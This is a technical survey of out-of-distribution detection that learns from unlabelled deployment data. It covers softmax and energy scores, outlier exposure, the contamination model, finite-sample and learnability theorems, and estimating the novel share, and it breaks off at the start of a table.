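# Training detectors of unfamiliar inputs on unlabelled deployment data: methods, guarantees and their assumptions

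## The task and the data it starts from

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs of a kind that its training data did not contain. For example, a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. In use, it may receive a photograph of a house number, but it has no output for "none of these". Its last layer divides a total probability of 100% among the ten classes, often giving nearly all of it to one, so the network may label the house number a truck with high confidence. A detector is a second function, built on top of the classifier or beside it, that should catch such inputs so that a person or a cautious fallback can handle them. One source of training data for the detector is the unlabelled images that the classifier receives in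 use, which mix familiar kinds, such as cats, with unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers.

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from $P_{\text{in}}$, the distribution that produced the labelled training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution, $P_{\text{out}}$. Most of this literature uses OOD more narrowly, to mean an input of a class absent from training. Under that usage, a truck in fog is not OOD for a model trained on trucks in clear weather, because "truck" is still the right answer.

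An OOD detector usually computes a score for each input, higher for more familiar ones, and accepts the input as ID if the score exceeds a threshold. It can wrongly reject a cat or accept a house number, and moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Most papers therefore hold the rate of the first error fixed and report the rate of the second. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 ID photographs and 500 house numbers. If the threshold that accepts 950 of the photographs also accepts 150 of the house numbers, FPR95 is 30%.

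The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. If three photographs score 9, 7 and 4, and two house numbers score 5 and 2, the photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 4 against 5). The AUROC is therefore 83%. Guessing gives 50%.

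Accuracy would mislead here, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). If nine inputs in ten are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 90% accurate. FPR95 and AUROC avoid this problem because neither depends on how common the OOD inputs are. For the same reason, they don't directly show what share of the alarms an operator sees would be false. In a stream of 1,000 inputs with 100 novel ones, the detector with an FPR95 of 30% rejects 70 novel inputs and 45 familiar ones, so about two in five of its alarms are false.

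### Scores from the classifier alone

The earliest of these detectors needed no OOD data at all. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers for an input $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as the score. It is a poor measure of confidence, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, so the ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 90% on the same test.

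Four years later Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with the energy,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)},$$

which tends to be low for familiar inputs, so that $-E(x)$ serves as the score. (The general formula has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) The two scores are closely related: the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, and in the sum these tendencies partly cancel. In one example a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, hardly a difference, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

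Across six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the change cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six datasets, including the one of house numbers. The gain was therefore mostly at the threshold that FPR95 uses. Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy tracks the density of the training data, but this claim is less secure than their measurements. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes neither its softmax output nor its training loss, but it shifts the energy by that amount, so ordinary classification training does not by itself determine an input's energy. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes the score as effective on networks that have finished training.

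### Outlier exposure

Between these two papers came a different idea: show the network some outliers during training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the network learns from labelled ID data and from an auxiliary set of unlabelled outliers at once. For a softmax classifier the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big].$$

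The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the probability on the correct label rises. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes, an even spread on an outlier gives a loss of 2.30, while 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. After training, the detector is again the maximum softmax probability, but the network has now learned to be less confident on outliers.

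For the auxiliary set, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small images scraped from the web. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of 100 classes. They also report FPR95, but with the roles reversed, as the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so those numbers cannot be compared with the ones from later papers. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, and some were quite unlike them. For example, a classifier of house-number digits became better at flagging emojis after exposure to ordinary web photographs.

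Not every auxiliary set works. When images distorted with noise were used as outliers, the network learned the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Variety mattered more than size. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to thirty CIFAR-100 classes rather than ten helped noticeably, but going beyond fifty hardly helped. Liu and colleagues later built an energy version, which penalises ID inputs with energy above one margin and outliers with energy below another. With the same kind of auxiliary data, it lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%, from 8.53% with outlier exposure.

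All of this assumes that the auxiliary set contains no ID examples. If it contains images of an ID class, such as cats, the second term of the loss teaches the network to be unsure about that class. For the benchmark, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich removed from the web scrape every image that also appears in CIFAR. The code repository for their *outlier exposure* paper offers a smaller set, 300K Random Images, from which they also removed images of the CIFAR classes and of the classes in two scene datasets often used for testing. This cleaning takes a fair amount of work and requires someone who can tell which images to remove.

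### Deployment data and the contamination model

Even a clean auxiliary set may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs a detector will face. A hospital's scanner, for example, produces its own kinds of odd image, and a web scrape may contain nothing like them. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) proposed instead using the inputs the classifier receives in deployment, which they call wild data. It needs no labels and takes almost no effort to collect, and its unfamiliar part is often much closer to what the detector will face than anything gathered beforehand. However, most wild data is probably familiar, which violates the assumption behind outlier exposure.

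The usual description of such data is the contamination model, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}, \qquad 0 < \pi \le 1.$$

Each wild input comes from $P_{\text{out}}$ with probability $\pi$, the novel share, and from $P_{\text{in}}$ otherwise. At $\pi = 0.1$, a log of 10,000 images contains about 1,000 novel ones, all unmarked. The learner has the labelled training set and this log, but no separate sample from $P_{\text{out}}$. Outside an experiment, $\pi$ is also unknown; Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, describes wild data as a mixture with an unknown mixing ratio. The two samples are enough to recover $P_{\text{out}}$ only under a further assumption about how $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ overlap.

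The model also includes the strong assumption that the familiar part of the wild data follows exactly the training distribution $P_{\text{in}}$, with the same proportion of cats and the same kind of camera.

With outlier exposure trained on the mixture, a network of unlimited capacity and data would still separate familiar from novel images, but with a smaller gap between them. Assume that every familiar image has one clear label and that no image could have come from both distributions. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, familiar images enter the loss with weight 1 in the term that pulls them towards their label and with weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the term that pulls them towards an even spread. With ten classes, the loss is lowest when the network puts 72% on the correct class for familiar images and 10% on every class for novel ones. Real networks have limited capacity and data, and,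 as one would expect, they do worse as $\pi$ shrinks and novel images become scarce. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues mixed 300K Random Images into CIFAR-100 data and tested on the same kind of random images, the FPR95 of outlier exposure was 44.29% with a pure outlier set and 75.33% at $\pi = 0.05$.

### The experiment that most papers share

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set up the experimental design behind much of the evidence on learning from wild data, and Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) followed it exactly in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* The ID data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. The experimenters keep 25,000 with their labels as the training set and strip the labels from the other 25,000, which become the familiar part of the wild data. The novel part comes from one other dataset: SVHN (house numbers),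 Textures, Places365 (scenes), or one of two versions of LSUN (also scenes). The novel share is 0.1 by default and ranges from 0.05 to 1 in some runs. The classifier is a Wide ResNet-40-2, a 40-layer image network that is small by current standards. Training on the mixture starts from a copy that can already classify the CIFAR images.

The wild data is mixed artificially, which limits what the results can show about real streams. Katz-Samuels and colleagues generate the mixture during training instead of using a fixed log of deployment data. At each step, their program draws 128 labelled images and 128 wild ones, taking each wild image from the novel dataset with probability $\pi$. At the default $\pi$, each step includes about 13 novel images on average, and $\pi$ stays constant throughout a run.

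The table gives the FPR95 that Katz-Samuels and colleagues measured for the methods described so far, averaged over the five novel datasets. Novel images made up 10% of the wild data, and the novel test images came from the same dataset as the novel images in the wild data.

| Method | Data used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | labelled ID only | 50.04% | 79.94% |
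| Energy | labelled ID only | 32.87% | 72.12% |
| Outlier exposure | labelled ID and wild | 7.38% | 18.89% |
| Energy version of outlier exposure | labelled ID and wild | 8.52% | 19.72% |

Even methods that wrongly treat the whole mixture as outliers beat the ID-only scores by a wide margin. Newer ID-only scores narrow the gap but don't close it. The best of the ten that Du and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100 reached 42.81%. The energy version led outlier exposure when the outliers were clean but no longer does, though its CIFAR-10 average has a standard error of 3.5 points and the difference may be noise. With outlier exposure, classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 71.65%, against 75.96% for the ordinary classifier. It is hard to say how much of that drop is due to the mixture because, as Du and colleagues point out, the ID-only methods had all 50,000 labelled images to learn from.

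The table's condition on the test images is important. It requires OOD inputs at test time to come from the same $P_{\text{out}}$ as those in the wild data, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the stationary setting. In the non-stationary setting, they come from a different distribution. To create this setting, the experimenters put 300K Random Images into the mixture and test on house numbers, textures and scenes.

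Results on house numbers show how much the settings can differ. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and no outliers in training, the maximum softmax probability has an FPR95 of 84.59% on house numbers. Outlier exposure lowers this only to 79.56% when a tenth of the wild data is random web images, but to 46.45% when the outlier set contains only random web images, and to 1.57% when a tenth of the wild data is house numbers. (The last run trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the other two outlier-exposure runs for 50, which can hardly explain a gap of that size.) Training on wild data that included the outliers used in the test therefore worked far better here than training on a pure set of web images. The same held for textures and both versions of LSUN, while on Places365 the pure web images did slightly better, 55.66% against 60.24%.

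The match between training and test does not fully explain these results. When random web images make up a tenth of the wild data and also serve as the test outliers, the setting is also stationary, but FPR95 is still 72.18%. House numbers look much alike, so a small share of them may be enough to learn their common features. Random web images vary much more, and the unfamiliar inputs in a real deployment stream could well be more like them than like a single tidy dataset.

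## Checking whether the mixture can be learned from

When house numbers make up a tenth of the wild data, they are far more common there than in the labelled CIFAR photographs, which include none. A learner with both samples can find this excess even though nobody has marked a single image as novel. To see when this works in general, write $p_{\text{in}}$, $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{wild}}$ for the densities of the three distributions and divide the contamination model by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$:

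$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The ratio on the left compares two distributions from which the learner has samples. A detector needs the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ on the right, which measures how much better an input fits the novel kinds than the familiar ones. As long as $\pi > 0$, the left-hand ratio rises whenever the right-hand one does, so both give the same ranking and the learner can rank inputs without knowing $\pi$. For example, if three images have right-hand ratios of 0, 1 and 100, their left-hand ratios are 0.9, 1 and 10.9 at $\pi = 0.1$, and 0.99, 1 and 1.99 at $\pi = 0.01$. The smaller $\pi$ narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order.

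One way to estimate the left-hand ratio is to train a classifier to tell labelled images from wild ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier gives an image with ratio $r$ a probability of $r/(1+r)$ of being wild. At $\pi = 0.1$, these probabilities are 47%, 50% and 92% for the three images. The user then picks the threshold on this output that accepts 95% of held-out ID images.

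The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why this ranking is the right one. Among all detectors that wrongly reject at most a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs, say 5%, the one that catches the most OOD inputs rejects those for which $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ exceeds some threshold. (If many inputs tie at the threshold, it may have to reject some of them at random.) *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) applies the lemma to both this ratio and $p_{\text{wild}}/p_{\text{in}}$. Because the two ratios rank inputs in the same order, the best detector for telling $P_{\text{in}}$ from $P_{\text{wild}}$ at a given $\alpha$ is also the best for telling $P_{\text{in}}$ from $P_{\text{out}}$. This reduces a problem with no labelled OOD examples to ordinary two-class learning with a limit on the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected.

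The lemma also shows what the older approach of rejecting inputs wherever $p_{\text{in}}$ is low assumes. That approach ranks inputs by $1/p_{\text{in}}$, which is optimal if $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant wherever familiar inputs occur. Blanchard and colleagues point out that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption implicitly. When the assumption is false, the approach can fail badly. Suppose each input is a single number, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel ones cluster around 0 with standard deviation 0.1. A detector that rejects the 5% of familiar inputs with the lowest density rejects the two tails and catches practically no novel inputs. The best detector rejects a narrow band around 0, which also contains 5% of the familiar inputs but 47% of the novel ones. The wild sample makes this band detectable because the novel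 inputs, though each looks ordinary on its own, make the sample denser around 0 than familiar inputs alone would.

### Why small novel shares are hard

The ranking survives any positive $\pi$, but errors in learning it grow as $\pi$ falls. Let $a_{\text{in}}$, $a_{\text{out}}$ and $a_{\text{wild}}$ be the shares of ID, OOD and wild inputs that a detector accepts. The contamination model gives

$$a_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,a_{\text{in}} + \pi\,a_{\text{out}}.$$

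If $\pi = 0.1$ and a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, it accepts 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% of the wild data. A detector that accepts the same share of ID inputs but only 10% of OOD inputs accepts 86.5%. Halving the rate of wrongly accepted OOD inputs therefore lowers the observable acceptance rate by only one percentage point. Solving the equation for $a_{\text{out}}$ means dividing by $\pi$, so an error of one point in $a_{\text{wild}}$ becomes an error of ten points in $a_{\text{out}}$.

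A mistake about ID inputs grows in the same way. If the detector actually rejects 6% of ID inputs where the user assumes 5%, $a_{\text{wild}}$ falls by 0.9 points without the detector catching one more novel input. The user would take this for a nine-point improvement on OOD inputs. The reduction theorem that Blanchard and colleagues proved covers both kinds of mistake. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a detector's accepted share of wild data exceeds the lowest possible at the chosen $\alpha$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which its rejected share of ID data exceeds $\alpha$. Then its accepted share of OOD data exceeds the lowest possible by at most

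$$\frac{\Delta + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{\pi}.$$

At $\pi = 0.1$, the excess on OOD data can be as high as 14 points when the excess is half a point on the wild data and one point on the ID data.

The same division by $\pi$ determines how much wild data a user needs. With $m$ independent wild inputs, the standard error of the measured $a_{\text{wild}}$ is $\sqrt{a_{\text{wild}}(1-a_{\text{wild}})/m}$, and the standard error of $a_{\text{out}}$ is this divided by $\pi$. The table gives the sample size needed to estimate $a_{\text{out}}$ to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, for a detector that accepts 20% of OOD inputs. The calculation assumes that $\pi$ and $a_{\text{in}}$ are known exactly. The row for $\pi = 1$ is the case of a clean sample of OOD inputs.

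| Novel share $\pi$ | Wild data accepted if 20% of OOD is accepted | Wild data accepted if 10% of OOD is accepted | Wild inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | about 250 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 86.5% | about 17,000 |
| 0.01 | 94.25% | 94.15% | about 830,000 |

The user also has to estimate $a_{\text{in}}$ from a finite set of held-out ID images. With 10,000 images, uncertainty about $a_{\text{in}}$ alone adds a margin of error to $a_{\text{out}}$ of about four percentage points at $\pi = 0.1$ and about 42 at $\pi = 0.01$. So even a huge log of wild data is not enough if novel inputs are rare and the held-out ID set is small.

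### The finite-sample theorem

These sample sizes are for measuring one detector that is already fixed. Training means choosing among many detectors, and with enough of them to choose from, some will look good on a particular sample by luck. Blanchard and colleagues bound the damage for a simple procedure: among all detectors in some set that reject at most slightly more than $\alpha$ of the ID sample, choose the one that accepts the fewest wild inputs. Their bound depends on the set's VC dimension $V$, which is the largest number of inputs that detectors in the set can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For a sample of size $k$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, let

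$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{V\log k - \log \delta}{k}}.$$

With $n$ ID inputs and $m$ wild ones, the chosen detector then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$a_{\text{out}} - a_{\text{out}}^{*} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\pi}\,(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m),$$

where $a_{\text{out}}^{*}$ is the accepted share of OOD inputs for the best detector in the set and $c$ is a constant. The share of ID inputs wrongly rejected also exceeds $\alpha$ by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow.

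The theorem requires $\pi > 0$, a finite $V$, independent draws from $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{wild}}$, and independence between the two samples. A further technical condition is that, for every $\alpha$, some detector in the set rejects exactly that share of ID inputs and is the best available at that level. If the set does not meet this condition, choosing at random between two detectors for each input can ensure it. The theorem does not restrict the shape of $P_{\text{out}}$, which may overlap with $P_{\text{in}}$. Blanchard and colleagues also let the set of detectors grow with the sample, which gives a procedure that approaches the best of all possible detectors for any $P_{\text{out}}$.

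The bound is of little use for choosing a sample size. The constant $c$ is unspecified, but even with $c = 1$, $V = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\pi = 0.1$ and 10,000 inputs in each sample, the right-hand side is about 1.95, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million inputs in each sample, it is 0.24. The theorem is better evidence of how the error depends on $\pi$ and sample size than of its value in any one case.

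The theorem also bounds the loss in the share of alarms that are genuine, with a multiplier of one over the share of wild data that the best detector rejects, instead of $1/\pi$. This detector rejects a share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs, which make up $1-\pi$ of the wild data, so the multiplier is at most $1/((1-\pi)\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi = 0.01$ that is about 20, compared with 100 for the accepted share of OOD inputs.

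The theorem is even harder to apply to deep networks. A network large enough to memorise its training data could learn which individual images came from the wild log and reject them all, including familiar ones, while accepting every labelled image. It would score perfectly in training, but its decisions on new images would be worthless. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved a version of the bound for a smooth loss suited to training, again with the factor $1/\pi$. They replaced the VC dimension with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. They acknowledge that deep networks fit random labels so well that this measure gives no useful limit. They reply that their training restrains the network by penalising large weights, starting from a trained classifier, using a small learning rate and requiring the network to go on classifying well. This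 is plausible, but they offer the last point as a conjecture, and the proof uses none of these restraints. Most of the support for using wild data with deep networks therefore comes from the experiments.

The reduction fails at $\pi = 0$, because both samples then come from $P_{\text{in}}$ and a classifier trained to separate them can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the area under the curve fell to nearly one half. Their remedy is to add a small share of artificial, uniformly distributed points to the wild sample. If there are no real novelties, the detector learns to reject regions where familiar inputs are rare. If there are, they increasingly outnumber the artificial points as the sample grows. The share of artificial points has to shrink as the sample grows, slowly enough to be useful at $\pi = 0$ and fast enough not to distort the detector when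 there are real novelties. The remedy looks weak for photographs, since uniformly random pixels are static, and a network can probably learn to reject static without learning much about anything else.

### What is possible with ID data alone

Unlabelled data usually help only modestly, if at all, in ordinary two-class learning, where both classes have labels. They matter much more in novelty detection, as the theory of learning without them shows. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that has only labelled ID data. The learner must choose from a given set of functions, each of which assigns every input either one of the $K$ familiar labels or an extra label, OOD. It knows that the pair of distributions $(P_{\text{in}}, P_{\text{out}})$ belongs to a specified collection, but not which pair it is. The risk of a function is its average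 loss on a test mixture in which an unknown share $q$ of inputs is OOD.

Under their definition, OOD detection is learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk of any function in the set as the ID sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection and every $q$. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on both the collection of distributions and the set of functions. In the table, the support of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs can fall, and an accept/reject rule is a function with all familiar labels merged into "accept".

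| Pairs of distributions | Functions the learner may choose from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Any set with at least two different accept/reject rules | Not learnable |
| Any collection that includes an overlapping pair | Sets that can reach zero risk on that pair's ID data and, with another function, on its OOD data | Not learnable |
| All pairs with disjoint supports | Sets with finite VC dimension that can reject any given input and have no upper limit on how many inputs a function accepts | Not learnable |
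| All pairs with disjoint supports, finitely many possible inputs, one ID class | Sets that can reject any given input and include "accept everything" | Learnable exactly when the set contains every rule, except perhaps "reject everything" |
| The same with several ID classes | An ID classifier combined with every accept/reject rule, except perhaps "reject everything" | Learnable, if rejecting a familiar input costs at least as much as mislabelling it |
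| Finitely many ID distributions, bounded inputs | Any set | Learnable exactly when one function can be nearly best on ID data and on all the OOD data that may accompany it |
| Pairs whose equal mixture has a density between fixed positive limits over a known region of finite size | Sets that can reach zero risk on every pair and have finite Natarajan dimension (a version of VC dimension for several classes) | Learnable |

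The negative results for overlapping distributions come from what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. Writing $R_q$ for the risk at test share $q$, and $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ for the risks on the two parts, the condition is that for every $q$

$$\inf_h R_q(h) = (1-q)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + q\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The condition means that handling ID data as well as possible must not get in the way of handling OOD data. It is necessary because the learner has no information about $q$ and must choose one function for all values of $q$. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. "Accept everything" has no risk on ID data and "reject everything" has none on OOD data, so the right-hand side is zero. But inputs between 0.5 and 1 could be either kind, and at $q = 0.5$ no detector has an error rate below 25%. A learner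 that accepts these ambiguous inputs does as well as possible at $q = 0.1$. At $q = 0.9$, its error rate is 45%, compared with 5% for the best detector, and more data does not reduce the difference.

This impossibility arises from requiring one detector to be best at every $q$. It holds even for a collection with a single pair of distributions, where someone could design the algorithm knowing both distributions. Users who fix the share $\alpha$ of ID inputs they are willing to reject avoid the problem, because the best detector at a given $\alpha$ is the same for every $q$.

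However, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on $q$. In a small case of the argument, there are only two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$, equally common among familiar data. If every novel input is $a$, the best ranking treats $b$ as more familiar than $a$ and has an AUROC of 75%. If every novel input is $b$, the same ranking has an AUROC of 25%, worse than guessing. ID data look identical in the two cases, so the learner can't use them to choose a ranking, however many it has. It can use wild data, because with $\pi = 0.1$ and all novel inputs equal to $a$, that input makes up 55% of the wild sample against 50% of the labelled one.

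Learning can still fail when the two distributions have disjoint supports. The negative result for this case covers fully connected networks of a fixed size on continuous inputs, and detectors that threshold the softmax probability or energy of such a network. Fang and colleagues show that, for these detectors, some network size makes OOD detection learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ different colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. In the one-class case, the network must be able to represent practically every way of dividing them into accepted and rejected, which a real network can hardly do.

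Fang and colleagues conjectured that finite VC dimension is enough for learnability if some function in the set always reaches zero risk. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also showed that disjoint supports are not enough, even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the required sample size depend on the distributions. Any finite ID sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and a learner that allows for all of them must reject too much familiar data. For every learning rule, some disjoint pair gives an expected error of at least about $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. At $q = 0.1$ that is 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

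The positive results all assume some knowledge about where OOD inputs can lie. With finitely many ID distributions, the learner only has to identify the right one from a known list. In the last row of the table, ID and OOD inputs together cover a known region with no areas of very low density, so any part of the region where ID examples never appear must belong to $P_{\text{out}}$.

Garov and Chaudhuri study the case where every OOD input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from the support of $P_{\text{in}}$. Their detector accepts whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the sample grows. If the ID support also has a known maximum width, one sample size is enough for all such distributions, though it may be enormous in high dimensions. They obtain similar results for disjoint supports if there is a known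 limit on how fast either the ID or the OOD density can change. If the ID support is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and $P_{\text{in}}$ has a density, the detector can accept the smallest convex region containing the training examples, but the sample size needed then depends on the distribution.

A clear gap is plausible between handwritten digits and photographs of scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar-looking objects, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is feasible for that pair. The decent results of ID-only scores on many benchmarks are consistent with the theory, because the novel images in those benchmarks may lie far from the familiar ones.

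### What wild data changes

Wild data provide enough information about $P_{\text{out}}$ to rank inputs, but recovering $P_{\text{out}}$ itself, or its share, also requires assuming irreducibility. For a set of detectors with finite VC dimension and a given $\pi > 0$, the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues covers all pairs of distributions at once, without requiring a gap between them. Without wild data, finite VC dimension is not enough even when the supports are disjoint. The two theories use different targets, since Blanchard and colleagues fix the share of ID inputs rejected while Fang and colleagues minimise risk at an unknown $q$. But in the example with inputs $a$ and $b$, the target is AUROC throughout, and the wild sample alone determines which ranking is right.

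Overlap between familiar and novel inputs still limits the result. In the example with familiar inputs between 0 and 1 and novel ones between 0.5 and 1.5, a detector that may reject 5% of familiar inputs can reject everything above 0.95. It still accepts 45% of the novel inputs, and more wild data cannot lower that figure. Wild data also cannot make up for a set of detectors that is too simple. When novel inputs cluster in the middle of the familiar ones, a detector that can only reject everything above some number, or everything below it, misses practically all of them at $\alpha = 0.05$. A richer set would solve this, but its higher VC dimension would require a larger sample, to which the factor $1/\pi$ also applies.

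### Assumptions the user has to check

The contamination model assumes that the familiar inputs in the log follow $P_{\text{in}}$, and a change in class proportions is enough to break this assumption. Suppose cats make up 10% of the training photographs but 20% of the familiar photographs in the log. With $\pi = 0.1$, the ratio $p_{\text{wild}}/p_{\text{in}}$ for a typical cat is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the same as for an image nine times as likely under $P_{\text{out}}$ as under $P_{\text{in}}$. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from the samples alone. A significant difference between the samples shows that $P_{\text{wild}}$ is not $P_{\text{in}}$, but either novel inputs or a change in the familiar ones could have caused it. The user therefore has to check whether the training set and the log come from the same cameras, period and mix of customers or patients, and whether the training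 set was filtered in a way that the log was not. Labelling a small random sample of the log would help to check the class proportions.

The examples must also be independent. Deployment logs often contain bursts, such as consecutive video frames or repeated uploads by one user. If 17,000 wild images consist of 170 clips with 100 nearly identical frames each, they carry about as much information as 170 separate images, and the margin in the earlier calculation grows from five points to about fifty. The user should count independent sources as well as images, and keep each source entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The labelled set and the log must also be independent of each other, and they are not if the same clips supplied both.

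Finally, as in the stationary setting, future OOD inputs must resemble those in the log, because the best ranking for one $P_{\text{out}}$ can be a bad ranking for another. If the novel inputs in the log all equal $a$ and later ones all equal $b$, the detector's AUROC falls from 75% to 25%. If the new inputs lie where neither sample has coverage, the ratio $p_{\text{wild}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is undefined there, and the detector's output depends on how the network extrapolates. Users can't rule out a new kind of input from old logs, but they can check how often new kinds have appeared before. If the inputs that people confirm as novel differ from month to month, next month's will probably differ too.

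## Estimating how much of the deployment data is novel

A detector can rank inputs without the novel share $\pi$, but without it nobody can work out how many novel inputs the detector accepts. Solving the mixture equation for the accepted share of OOD inputs gives

$$a_{\text{out}} = a_{\text{in}} - \frac{a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{wild}}}{\pi}.$$

The detector in the earlier example accepts 95% of ID inputs, 20% of OOD inputs and, at $\pi = 0.1$, 87.5% of the wild data. A user who believed $\pi$ was 0.08 would calculate that the detector accepts about 1% of OOD inputs, and one who believed it was 0.12 would calculate 32.5%. Users also need $\pi$ to correct a training loss for the familiar inputs in the wild data and to judge how pure a filtered set of candidate outliers will be.

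Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. The learner has a sample from a mixture and a sample from one of its components, and must estimate that component's share of the mixture. Here the known component is $P_{\text{in}}$ and its share is $1-\pi$.

### Why the data alone do not determine the share

Even unlimited data leave $\pi$ open. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and $1-\pi$, moving an amount $\gamma$ of familiar probability into the novel part gives

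$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi-\gamma)\,P_{\text{in}} + (\pi+\gamma)\,P'_{\text{out}}, \qquad P'_{\text{out}} = \frac{\pi P_{\text{out}} + \gamma P_{\text{in}}}{\pi+\gamma}.$$

Both descriptions give the same wild distribution, so we cannot distinguish them from samples. At the extreme, we could describe the whole log as novel, with $P'_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{wild}}$. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define $\pi$ as the smallest novel share that can explain the difference between $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{wild}}$. This is the true share if $P_{\text{out}}$ is irreducible, which means that no portion of the novel inputs is distributed exactly like the training data. Formally, no distribution $Q$ and no $\gamma > 0$ satisfy $P_{\text{out}} = \gamma P_{\text{in}} + (1-\gamma)Q$.

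Familiar inputs contribute $(1-\pi)P_{\text{in}}(A)$ to the probability of any set $A$ of inputs in the wild data, so the ratio $P_{\text{wild}}(A)/P_{\text{in}}(A)$ is at least $1-\pi$. The lowest value of this ratio over all sets equals the largest familiar share compatible with the two distributions, and subtracting it from 1 gives the smallest novel share. Sanderson and Scott (2013) use this fact in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*.

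An example with three bins shows what can go wrong. Let $P_{\text{in}} = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $\pi = 0.2$.

| $P_{\text{out}}$ | $P_{\text{wild}}$ | $P_{\text{wild}}/P_{\text{in}}$ in bins 1 and 2 | Estimate of $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
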